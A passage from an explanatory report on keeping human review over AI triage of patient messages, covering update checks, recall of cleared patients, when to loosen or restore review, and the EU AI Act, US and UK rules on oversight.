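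The service should compare decisions case by case, not by totals. Suppose an update changes the decision in 12 cases, ten of them from referral to clearance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The service should then keep the old version or lower the threshold until it has read the ten cases. It should also hide the comparison set from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the model to it, and add to the set each new miss that the audits find.

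### Return advice, recall and a way to reach a person

Some patients will get past both the model and the reviewer, and a safety net provides another chance to catch them. Return advice works best if it specifies which changes matter and when to call. The woman with the stomach ache should be told to call back at once if the pain moves to the lower right, she develops a fever or she cannot keep water down, and to call on Tuesday morning if she is no better. "Come back if you are worried" leaves the judgement to someone who has just been told that she can stay at home.

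With a recall date, follow-up does not depend on the patient's memory. The software can message her on Tuesday to ask whether the pain is better, the same or worse, and put her on a call list unless she answers "better". If 900 of the month's cleared patients have symptoms that could still develop, and a fifth of them report no improvement or do not reply, staff would need to make 180 calls. Over 20 working days, that is nine calls a day, or 45 minutes at five minutes each.

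Griffin Health in Connecticut runs a recall system for small spots on the lung found by chance on scans, a few of which are early cancers. Its radiologists were already recording the spots, but with more than 100,000 imaging studies a year, nobody could track whether each patient had the recommended follow-up. Software now reads the radiology reports and produces a daily list, according to TechTarget's *Griffin Health combines AI & navigation in lung nodule follow-up program*. A radiologic technologist checks each patient's records, including those from other providers, and contacts the family doctor or the patient if the follow-up has not happened. The article gives no figures for completed follow-ups or cancers found, but it shows that recall needs someone whose job is to chase patients, and that this person need not be a doctor.

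Every message that clears a patient should include a phone number or button that lets them reach a person without repeating the form. If a patient uses it, the practice should treat that as a reason to review the original decision.

### When to loosen review and when to restore it

A service can safely reduce review only for the kinds of patients it has enough evidence on. Suppose a practice will accept two missed patients for every 1,000 it clears with a short-lived cough. Reviewing about 4,000 randomly chosen messages from these cleared patients and finding no more than three misses would support that limit. At 500 messages a month this takes eight months, so practices that use the same model and prompt should pool their results. Reviewers also overlook some misses. If they catch only half, finding three means there were about six, so the practice should also check the same patients' later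 records. Review continues for groups with too few cases, as it does for patients with black or brown skin under the staged move to autonomous use of DERM.

Restoring review should take much less evidence, because a needless month of extra reading does less harm than a month of missed patients. One workable rule is to restore it when the monthly sample of 500 contains at least two misses. At the miss rate in the example, chance alone would trigger this rule in about one month out of 13. If the rate rose to five per 1,000, the rule would be triggered in about seven months out of ten. Review should also resume immediately after a single case of serious harm, a failed test on the fixed set or an unannounced change of model.

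A practice that has given its reviewing hours to other work may not have the staff to restore review quickly. It needs a fallback it can start immediately, such as sending every message to the ordinary queue, as it did before it had the model.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most explicit rule on human oversight, but it does not yet apply to medical AI. Under the AI Act, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that this covers the vast majority of AI devices. A triage tool can also count as high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists emergency patient triage. RAPS reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, such systems may be medical devices as well.

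The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse any decision, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no such rule for patients, so it does not require a clinician to read every clearance or any particular share of them. It also sets no time limit or minimum catch rate. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in Pakistan.

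The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the clinic's own duties. The clinic must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, but may decide how to organise its staff. It must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the supplier and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents it identifies, but the article does not expressly require it to look for misses among cleared patients. The clinic must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for slow-growing cancers, so a screening service should keep them for years.

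The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For the systems in Annex III, they take effect on 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier with a product in use today may therefore have good reason to avoid a major redesign.

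The rules could still change before 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that suppliers need not meet the same requirement twice. The Commission's power to do this covers Article 14 but not the clinic's duties in Article 26, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate reform of device law could remove most of the Act's requirements for medical devices, which Germany's TÜV association of testing bodies warned against in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Technical standards are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

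In the United States, whether a clinician can review the basis for software's recommendations helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for a recommendation and are not meant to rely primarily on it. The exemption does not require them to carry out that review. However, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support generally treats software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, because a hurried clinician is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation. The exemption also does not cover software that advises patients directly, such as a tool that closes a message with self-care advice. Software that counts as a device does not necessarily need a clinician to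 review its every decision, as the authorisation of IDx-DR shows.

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 mainly bind manufacturers. Amendments in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. The regulations have no counterpart to Article 14 and leave clinics to decide who reviews which patients and how quickly.
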